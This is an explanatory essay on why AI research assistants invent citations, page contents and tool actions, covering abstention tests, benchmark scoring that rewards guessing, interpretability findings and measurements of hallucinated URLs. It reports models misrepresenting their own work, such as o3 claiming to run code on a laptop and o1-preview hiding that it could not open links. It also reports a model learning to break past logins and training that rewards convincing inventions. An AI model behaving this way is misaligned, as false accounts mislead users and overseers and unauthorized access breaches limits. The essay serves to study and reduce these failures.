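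When OpenAI trained a model with broken tools, it deliberately rewarded the model for admitting failure, and the model learned to do so. Anthropic's model learned to break in instead, because its login tasks accidentally rewarded that more than admitting failure.

A tool that only fetches pages doesn't let a model enter a password, so the reporter's search-augmented system couldn't try to log in on the auditor's page. An agent that controls a browser could try. If it succeeded, its citation would be accurate, but it would have entered a system that the reporter had no permission to use.

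### When part of the evidence is there

Retrieval often gives a model only part of what it needs. In the reporter's case, the snippet and the newspaper article are both relevant to the question, but neither is enough to answer it. Before answering, the model has to check that what it found settles the question, not just that it is on the topic. *Sufficient Context*, by Joren and colleagues, and *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, both study when a model has enough information to answer.

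AbstentionBench tests whether a model abstains when a question is underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. OpenAI ran it on the same two models it had tested with broken tools. The main measure, recall, is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. It rose from 44% for o3 to 53% for gpt-5-thinking, a far smaller improvement than with broken tools, and gpt-5-thinking still answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined. The comparison suggests that a model can learn to report a broken tool without becoming equally good at recognizing when it lacks enough information to answer. However, the two tests differ in many ways, and AbstentionBench doesn't involve pages that fail to open.

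Abstention also matters because a model that can't open a source may fall back on memory. OpenAI tested models from memory, without web access, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The small model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, so it almost never abstained. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, left about half the questions unanswered, which reduced wrong answers to 26% while correct answers fell only to 22%. The larger gpt-5-thinking still attempted about 95% of the questions and got 40% of the whole set wrong.

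Newer models don't always abstain more often. On a similar test without web access, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Anthropic scored the test by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, and the two models scored about the same. A user who wants as many answers as possible might prefer Mythos 5.1, but the extra wrong answers are a bigger problem for someone who can't check them.

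Unlike these tests, those in *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) gave the model a way to find the missing information. Bronder gave two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4, small invented tables with five candidates. In one type of task, a candidate qualified only if every field in its row read "YES", and the model had to name the one qualifying candidate or answer that the table didn't establish one. One field was marked "NOT_SUPPLIED", which the instructions defined as unknown, not false. The instructions also prohibited assumptions, gave the field's location and allowed one tool call to look it up.

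Bronder counted a claim as unsupported if the model named a candidate even though the missing field could have changed the correct answer. A program tested whether the field could change the answer by trying every possible value. Lucky guesses therefore counted as unsupported.

Gemma 4 looked up the field in all 512 responses. Of Qwen's 512 responses, 469 included the lookup and 33 (6.4%) contained an unsupported claim. In one of those 33, Qwen began by recognizing that the missing field could change the result, but then made the inference the instructions had ruled out, that the candidate shouldn't count because a "YES" couldn't be confirmed.

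The failures were also inconsistent. Bronder ran each prompt twice with different random settings, and 29 of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported claim did so in only one of the two runs. A user who asked again might therefore have received a checked answer. Likewise, one successful trial gives little assurance that a system will check the next time.

Bronder then returned to each of the 33 unsupported claims and continued from that exact point with each of three versions of a tool result, which differed by a single character. Qwen withdrew the claim in all 33 cases when the result showed that it didn't hold, and kept it in all 33 when the result supported it. Qwen also kept the claim in all 33 cases when the tool reached the right field but returned no value.

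The empty result is the closest match in this experiment to a page that opens without the right text. Qwen made a claim, the lookup returned nothing, and Qwen kept the claim unchanged. However, Bronder selected cases in which the model had already committed to a claim, whereas a search-augmented model usually tries to open a page before it answers. The result therefore applies most directly to an agent that drafts a statement and then looks for a source to confirm it.

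In a separate experiment with 64 such tables, Bronder tested an automatic check by outside software. Whenever the software detected an unsupported claim, it requested the missing evidence. Qwen made unsupported claims in 21 cases despite a written ban on assumptions. Ten of these answers were wrong and eleven were right by luck. After the check, all ten wrong answers became correct and the eleven lucky ones stayed the same, raising the number of correct answers from 54 to 64.

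Bronder used artificial tasks and one fixed setup of each model, so neither the 6.4% nor Gemma's perfect record is an estimate for web research. His automatic check also wouldn't carry over to web pages, because it relies on listing every value a table field might have, and a program can't list everything an unread audit might contain. Software could instead apply a cruder rule and block any citation to a page whose fetch returned an error. In the reporter's case, this would stop the citation if the auditor's server returned an error code, but not if it sent the login page with a success status.

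## Why the invented replacement is plausible and confident

When an AI system invents the contents of an audit it couldn't open, the result usually looks right. "The auditor found that the city overpaid by 12%" is the kind of sentence auditors write, and the link beside it may follow the same format as the auditor's other web addresses. Researchers have looked for causes in how models learn to predict text, how developers score them, how a trained model recognizes which facts it has learned, and how companies train models to reason. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

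### References are easy to imitate

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. References are easy to learn because their form is regular. A journal reference has surnames, a year and a title, and a web address has a domain and a few words joined by hyphens. If an auditor's site holds "parks-audit-2024.pdf" and "housing-audit-2025.pdf", "bus-contracts-audit-2026.pdf" is a likely continuation whether or not the file exists.

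In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. The actual dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. All three invented titles belong to the right field, and nothing in their wording would make a reader suspicious.

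Many invented titles recombine real ones. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, give the example "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". No such paper turned up, but a real one has the same opening and ends "for Grid Computing", and another is called "Access Control in Cloud Computing". Other invented titles followed a template, such as "A survey on" plus the topic.

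### Errors from clean data

A model can repeat falsehoods from its training data, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a pretrained model would produce errors even if the data contained none. Their argument extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which opens with the example of references to nonexistent articles.

The proof compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of recognizing one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and a program has to sort them. Any language model can serve as this program: it accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above a threshold, set at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write errors:

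```
error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ
```

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of erroneous ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, one date is right, 364 are wrong, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the sorting error rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess would be wrong.

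To extend this from one birthday to a whole body of facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts the model has never seen. They use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. A pretrained model's error rate should therefore be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear again and again in the training data.

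This result assumes that each fact is random and independent of the others, so that no pattern helps the model guess it, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that the questions come in the same proportions as in the training data. The full formula subtracts a correction that shrinks as the data grows, from nearly 12 percentage points for a million training examples to half a point for a billion. With a million examples, the guaranteed 20% would fall to about 8%.

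References fit these assumptions only partly. A paper's topic doesn't determine its year of publication, but it does make some titles much more likely than others, so a model can guess a title better than it can guess a birthday. The audit's finding is closer to a birthday. If the auditor published the report after the model's training ended, the finding can't be in the training data.

The bound also covers only pretrained models. The proof requires a model to be well calibrated, and pretrained models tend to be. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and less so afterwards. But a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the bound doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the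 claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain. The proof therefore convincingly explains where inventions come from, but not why they persist after the later training that is supposed to remove them.

### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or an abstention. A model that is 40% confident in an answer therefore scores 0.4 points on average by giving it and gets nothing by abstaining, and even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined score this way, and the tenth, WildBench, can give an abstention partial credit.

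This scoring also encourages answers that are more specific than the evidence supports. A model asked for a date may get credit for guessing "September 30" but will get none for "sometime in autumn." Likewise, "the city overpaid by 12%" might match an answer key, but "the auditor probably had criticisms" almost certainly won't.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. A model with confidence p then expects to earn

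```
p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
```

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) At a confidence of 0.4, the guess is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so the model does better by abstaining.

Changing the penalty for errors can reverse a ranking of models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but makes almost three times as many errors. Subtracting one point per error gives o4-mini a score of −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this pair to illustrate the problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the updated version of the paper that appeared in *Nature*.

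The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is harder to show that benchmark scoring causes models to invent things. A benchmark score isn't automatically a training reward, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize for these scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. To demonstrate the incentive, they had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they didn't match. Wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this check. Developers don't always follow the incentive, though. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy.

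### A grader who cannot see the failed fetch

Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. Citations add another difficulty because the grader may not know whether the system opened the cited page.

Suppose a developer trains the reporter's system on tasks like the bus audit, with a grader who reads the finished answer but not the record of tool calls. "I couldn't open the report" earns 0. An invented finding with a link to the audit earns 1 if the grader accepts it, whether or not it is true. If the grader accepts nine out of ten such findings, then even with a penalty of 3 points for each rejected one, the average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, which is still better than admitting the failure.

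Training of this kind would also make inventions more plausible. The grader would reject clumsy inventions and reward those that read like a real audit, so the model would learn to write convincing ones. Giving the grader the correct answer would help only partly, because a lucky guess about the audit would still get full marks. To reward the model for reporting a failed fetch, the grader needs information showing that the fetch failed. OpenAI had this information when it trained gpt-5-thinking because it had disabled the tools itself.

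### Familiar names

Scoring generally encourages a model to guess, but the same model may answer "I don't know" about one person and invent facts about another. How it recognizes names seems to explain part of this difference.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by breaking it down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept. One group of features leads the model to reply that it can't answer, and appears to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When the researchers asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't know, these features stayed active and the model apologized. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".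 The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same mechanism behind a wrong reference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study, the model replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. Karpathy's name had activated several of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. Recognizing his name had apparently been enough to make the model answer, whether or not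 it had information about his papers.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar signals in three smaller open models, two of Google's Gemma 2 models and one Llama 3.1 model. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One internal signal responded almost only to known entities and another almost only to unknown ones, such as a film called "20 Angry Men" or a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

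Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smallest model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly across the whole set. Ferrando and colleagues found both signals in the pretrained version of the model, before it learned to act as a chatbot. Later training therefore seems to have linked these existing signals to refusal.

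This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the signals changed the answers, but it is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. They had to push the features much harder than the original prompts did. Their account also predicts that activating the "unknown name" features would make the model refuse the Michael Jordan question, but activating them was not enough.

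Neither study tested documents found by a search. The audit's title and address, which the search put into the context, might make the audit seem familiar in the way Karpathy's name did, even though the finding is missing. But a mention in the context may not have the same effect as fame in the training data.

Sentence structure may also lead a model to continue an invention. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues used a trick prompt to get Claude 3.5 Haiku to start giving instructions it would normally refuse to give. It refused only when it began a new sentence, and the pressure to stay grammatical and consistent with its own words seemed to keep it from stopping sooner. Similarly, a model that has already written "The auditor found that" may invent a finding because that is the natural way to complete the sentence.

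### Can a model detect its own inventions?

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether models can identify which of their own references are invented. They had six models list five references on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for the exact titles. The search found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's titles and 76.7% of the worst model's, a version of Llama 2. These models date from 2023 or earlier and worked from memory, so the rates don't describe current systems.

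The researchers then questioned each model about its own references. They asked directly, and repeatedly, whether each paper exists. They also tested this indirectly by asking who wrote the paper in three separate sessions and comparing the answers. A model that has seen a paper should name the same authors each time, while one that is inventing them will probably name different ones.

Both methods worked fairly well for GPT-4. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of real from invented references, Agrawal and colleagues found that the best direct question scored 0.89 and the indirect question 0.88. Combining the methods scored higher. The indirect method worked better than the direct one for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, and neither worked well for the smaller Llama models.

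GPT-4 thus often had information that could have exposed an invented reference, but didn't use it when writing the list. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the problem comes at least partly from how a model generates text, and that developers might reduce it without retraining the model.

The method treats consistent answers as a sign that a book is real, but it fails on some of the most plausible inventions. GPT-4 made up a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named the same two authors, Hillier and Lieberman, in all three sessions. They wrote a real book called "Introduction to Operations Research", and the invented title was so close to it that the model's answers were consistent.

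Ferrando and colleagues instead looked inside a small Gemma chatbot and found a signal that distinguished right answers from wrong ones before the model had written them, with a score of 0.73 on the same scale. That is clearly better than chance, but a system that abstained on this signal alone would withhold many correct answers and let many errors through. Asking the model directly was no substitute, because when they asked a Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

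### Actions that never happened

A model can also invent the work behind an answer. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in 2025 and found that it sometimes made up actions. *Tendency to make up actions?* (2025) describes a case in which o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. o3 has access to some tools but not to a laptop. For the bus audit, the equivalent would be falsely claiming "I checked the report on the auditor's website".

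OpenAI's own tests also suggested that its newer reasoning models hallucinated more than earlier ones. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier o1 and 14.8% for o3-mini.

One suspected cause is training. OpenAI trains this series with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not penalize a false account of how the model reached it. A missing record could also lead a model to invent an account. If the software discards the chain of thought after each reply, a user who asks "How did you get this number?" is asking about text that is no longer in the context. The model can then only write a normal-sounding explanation, which could include a laptop because models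 learn from what human programmers write, and a human programmer might well mention one.

The evidence that reasoning training is to blame is weak. o1 and o3-mini are also reasoning models, and they hallucinated at most half as often as o3. gpt-5-thinking also learned through reinforcement learning, and it misreported broken tools far less often than o3. What the training rewards therefore probably matters more than whether it teaches reasoning.

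The behavior isn't limited to OpenAI's reasoning models. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, and it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. They found no sign of a real calculation in its internal activity, although their method could have missed one. When the user suggested a final answer, the model worked backwards from it to find a cosine value that would fit.

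### Deception or error?

Commentators disagree about what to call this behavior. thezvi's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* uses the harshest word and quotes a user, Peter Wildeford, who complained that o3 "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as ordinary statistical errors that scoring then encourages, though they also compare models to students who bluff in exams, which suggests something less innocent than a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues describe the calculator claim as "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making things up without regard for the truth, whereas a liar has to know the truth in order to hide it.

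OpenAI's figures for deceptive answers can't settle this, because its definition covers any answer that misrepresents what the model did. We would need to know whether the model, when it made the claim, had information that the claim was false, and whether that information affected what it wrote.

OpenAI's researchers asked o1-preview, an early reasoning model, for a brownie recipe with online references. The model acknowledged in its chain of thought that it couldn't access web addresses but didn't tell the user, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*. This is hard to call an honest mistake about its own abilities, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to mislead anyone, since it may simply have carried on with the task.

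The wrong Karpathy reference looks much more like an error than deception. The features for a known answer were active and the "can't answer" features were suppressed, so the model's internal state matched its confident reply. Fully active "can't answer" features behind an equally confident reply would point towards deception. Researchers could also tell a model that someone will compare its answer with the log of its tool calls. If it then invented fewer page contents, ignorance could not be the whole explanation, because the warning would contain no information about the pages.

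Researchers can also ask a model for a separate report on its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five hallucination tests. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations.

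These confessions may not show that the model had detected its hallucinations when it answered. In 11% of all cases, it confessed to a hallucination it hadn't committed. That is about a fifth of the answers without hallucinations, so some of the correct confessions may come from a general tendency to confess. The model may also have detected an error only when it reviewed its answer. It can't confess to errors it doesn't detect, which limits the method's use against the most convincing inventions.

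The distinction matters more to developers than to readers, who get the same false citation either way. If the model mistakes familiarity for knowledge, it needs a better signal of when it lacks the information. If it has that signal and produces the citation anyway, as o1-preview seems to have done, developers have to change what they reward.

### Would paying for abstention help?

Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks should state in each question how they score errors and abstentions. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. The table, from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives the average score per question when a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. The last column adds the check in which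 the model answers twice and compares the two answers.

| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models did better when they were told the scoring, and better again with the check. They also abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, every model without the check scored below zero, which is worse than answering nothing. Stating a threshold helps only if the model can judge whether its answer meets it, and these models were overconfident.

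The experiment changed the instructions, not the training, so it doesn't show that models trained under such scoring would invent less. The best evidence for that is OpenAI's training with broken tools, where rewarding admissions was followed by far fewer deceptive answers. But rewarding admissions could also teach a model to give up after one timeout when a second attempt would have opened the page.

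Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be, and that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the case. A wrong expansion of an acronym is less serious than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstaining is crude. The best reply to the reporter would admit that the audit didn't open, then pass on what the local newspaper writes. That reply falls between a full answer and an abstention, and a grader with only those three categories might give it no more credit than "I don't know".

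The proposal also gives correct answers the same credit regardless of their source. Suppose the model is 80% confident, from its general knowledge of audits, that the auditor criticized the contracts. With a threshold of 0.75, stating this as the audit's finding earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the scoring rewards the model for describing a document it never opened. To discourage that, a grader would have to check the record of tool calls and count a citation to an unread page as an error even when the sentence is true.

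## Web addresses and references that do not exist

A program can check whether a cited source exists by requesting its web address (URL) or looking up its title, without needing to understand the source. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested addresses given by search-augmented models and deep research agents. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't open, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed, even though the systems could search the web.

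### Live, stale and hallucinated

In the study, a program requested each address and counted it as non-resolving if it returned an error or didn't connect. The exception was the code 403 (access refused), which academic publishers often send to automated visitors even when the page exists. For each non-resolving address, the program looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. Rao and colleagues call a non-resolving address stale if the archive has a copy from any date, because a page must once have existed there, and hallucinated if the archive has none.

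They also released urlhealth, a free 83-line tool that applies a more cautious version of the test. When an address fails, the tool classifies it only if the error is a 404 and otherwise labels it "unknown".

| What happens at the address | Label in the study | Label from urlhealth |
|---|---|---|
| The page opens | Live | Live |
| 404, and the archive has a copy | Stale | Dead |
| 404, and the archive has no copy | Hallucinated | Likely hallucinated |
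| 403 | Not counted as non-resolving | Unknown |
| 401 or a timeout, and the archive has no copy | Hallucinated | Unknown |
| An apology sent with a success code | Live | Live |

The test could make two kinds of error with the city auditor's report. The real report is behind a login, so the study's rule labels its address hallucinated if the server returns a 401 code and the archive never saved the file. The rule also counts a made-up address on the auditor's site as live if the site returns an error page with a success code for unknown addresses.

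### Rates for ten systems

The first set of addresses came from DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Other researchers had already collected answers from 23 systems, and Rao and colleagues analyzed ten. Among those they left out were three whose addresses all came out as hallucinated, which they took as a sign that these systems hadn't really searched. The study gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but the counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269, so the larger number probably includes systems outside the analysis. Six of the ten were:

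| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

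Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents hallucinate web addresses more often than ordinary search-augmented models, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But the 10.7% pools only two agents, and almost three-quarters of the addresses came from Google's. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, which is lower than the average for search-augmented models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about deep research agents in general, though it is good evidence about Google's.

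Rao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gap between the two agents. An agent that reads many pages may blend their addresses into plausible new ones, and OpenAI may have restricted its agent to citing pages it had visited. They couldn't see inside either system to check. Later results count against the idea that long research alone produces broken addresses. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum number of tool calls for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 2 to 150, and more than 92% of the cited links worked at every setting.

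Four OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, had no stale addresses: every broken address they gave lacked an archived copy. A search index always contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies addresses from search results should occasionally cite one. Rao and colleagues therefore suspect that these models wrote addresses from memory rather than from the search results.

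Memorization doesn't fully explain the pattern, though. A model that learned addresses from old training data should also produce some addresses of real pages that have since disappeared, and those would show up as stale. The four models produced only about 110 broken addresses in total, and even a tracking code added to each address might have kept the archive from finding a match.

### Differences between fields

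The second set, ExpertQA, contains 2,177 questions from specialists in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 and collected 168,021 addresses, of which 8.2% did not resolve. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate varied the most, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues point out that medical pages often move or disappear as guidelines change.

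These figures don't measure invented citations. For ExpertQA, Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the search records that accompany each answer, not from the answer's text. A dead address in those records may come from an outdated search index, and the model may never have cited it. The instructions asked for academic sources, yet 18% of GPT-5.1's addresses led to the discussion site Reddit, which suggests that these records can differ greatly from a list of citations. The differences between fields therefore probably reflect how fast pages disappear more than how often models invent addresses.

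Reddit also makes GPT-5.1's rate uncertain. The site limits automated requests, so Rao and colleagues opened some of its addresses by hand and then counted all of them as live. If every Reddit address were broken, GPT-5.1's non-resolving rate would be 26.7% instead of 8.5%.

### Are the rates lower bounds?

Gaps in the archive raise the hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues report, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it counts as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues nevertheless call their rates conservative lower bounds. The archive evidently covers the pages that search tools cite much better than it covers the web as a whole, since 65% of the broken addresses from OpenAI's research agent had archived copies, while the Internet Archive estimates that it has preserved roughly 15% of all dead pages. The gaps therefore inflate the rates much less than the 15% estimate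 would suggest.

Even if the archive holds 65% of the dead pages that these systems cite, every "hallucinated" address from OpenAI's agent could be a real page that the archive missed, and so could most of those from the two Claude models. For Google's agent, missed pages would account for about 3 of the 13 percentage points, leaving around 10% of its addresses unexplained.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, found a sign of this error when they applied Rao and colleagues' categories to newer models. Some of the addresses labeled as hallucinated had come from the search results. A search engine might return a malformed address, but it seems more likely that the pages were real and the archive had never saved them.

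Other errors push the rates down. If a publisher's site returns 403 to every automated request, an invented address on that site also returns 403 and is left out of the count. Rao and colleagues reply that addresses returning 403 are nearly all real. They reopened 383 of them in an automated browser and classed 99.7% as not dead. But only 15.9% displayed the page. Another 83.8% led to a paywall or some other block, which shows that the website works but not that the page exists. Because there are errors in both directions, the published rates are rough estimates rather than lower bounds.

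*LongSearchEval* (2026), a later test, handles blocked pages more carefully. Its checking software retries a failed page before judging it. If all the sources for a claim fail only because of timeouts, blocks or similar access problems, the software records an access failure, separate from fabricated addresses.

### Newer models

The DRBench answers came from models released in 2024 and 2025. Amani and colleagues tested several models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, and also analyzed chat histories donated by 613 users of four chatbots. They classified only 1% to 2% of cited addresses as hallucinated in both the tests and the chat histories, compared with 3% to 13% on DRBench. Part of the drop may come from easier questions, because their prompts came from ordinary conversations, while DRBench consists of demanding research tasks.

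Onweller and colleagues did use research tasks. Among the 11 closed models they tested, the share of links that worked ranged from 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.4. The researchers counted 403 errors and timeouts as failures, so the share of invented addresses was probably well below 6%. For two of the three open models, 81% and 84% of links worked. The newest model in either study, Grok 4.3, came out in May 2026, so neither shows how the models of late 2026 perform.

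### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by giving three models urlhealth as a tool for 435 of the ExpertQA questions. Each model could then check its addresses and replace the broken ones before finishing its answer.

| Model | Non-resolving, without the tool | Non-resolving, final answers with the tool | Unknown, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
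| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

GPT-5.1's starting rate of 16.0% is almost double its 8.5% in the main study. The repair experiment used only a fifth of the questions and applied urlhealth's rule, which counts a page as broken only if it returns 404. That narrower rule should lower the rate, and Claude's did fall, from 9.4% to 4.9%. GPT-5.1's rose, so the selection of questions or addresses must also have affected the rates, but Rao and colleagues don't explain how. The comparison of each model with and without the tool is more reliable because both rates use the same rule and questions.

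The study's text also gives a final rate of 0.6% for GPT-5.1, which covers only the addresses in its final answers. The results table lists 0.6% dead and 1.8% likely hallucinated, or 2.4% together, because it covers every address the model proposed, including those it discarded after checking.

Neither version counts the unknown addresses, which make up 10% to 20% of the total, as broken. Most are unknown because of timeouts, paywalls or blocks. When Rao and colleagues reopened 600 unknown addresses from the earlier ExpertQA run in an automated browser, 11% were dead. If the same share holds for GPT-5.1's final answers, about 3% of its addresses were still broken, not 0.6%. The starting rate also leaves out unknown addresses, so the improvement is still large.

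The repair works only if the model acts on the tool's results. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were broken. The tool also doesn't check whether a page supports the sentence citing it, so a model could pass by replacing an invented link to the bus audit with a link to the auditor's home page.

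### Allowing only retrieved addresses

Developers could prevent a system from citing any page it hasn't retrieved, instead of checking addresses afterwards. Rao and colleagues recommend research on restricting models to pages they have visited. Some systems already work in a similar way, with the model writing only a label and software filling in the address.

A filter can do the same job after the model has written its citations. *Wayfinder* (2026) describes a system that learns from an agent's past citations where to search. It stores a cited document only if the document also appears in the record of what the agent's tools returned:

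```
verified citations = cited documents ∩ retrieved documents
```

The filter discards any identifier that matches no retrieved document. Similarly, *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) presents a test for web agents in which each agent must submit a list of every address it visited. For tasks that require source links, the test checks that the cited pages are on the list.

Such a rule would remove few citations. In Amani and colleagues' data, about 95% or more of the cited addresses on every platform came from the search results. It would sometimes block a good citation, such as the correct address of a well-known law that the model reproduces from its training data.

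A developer would also have to decide what counts as retrieved. If appearing in the search results is enough, the model may cite the auditor's report after seeing half a sentence in a snippet. If the model must open the page, the log has to record whether the attempt succeeded. OpenAI's record of page openings has no field for the outcome, so a filter based on it would accept the auditor's report even though the system never got past the login.

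### References written without a search

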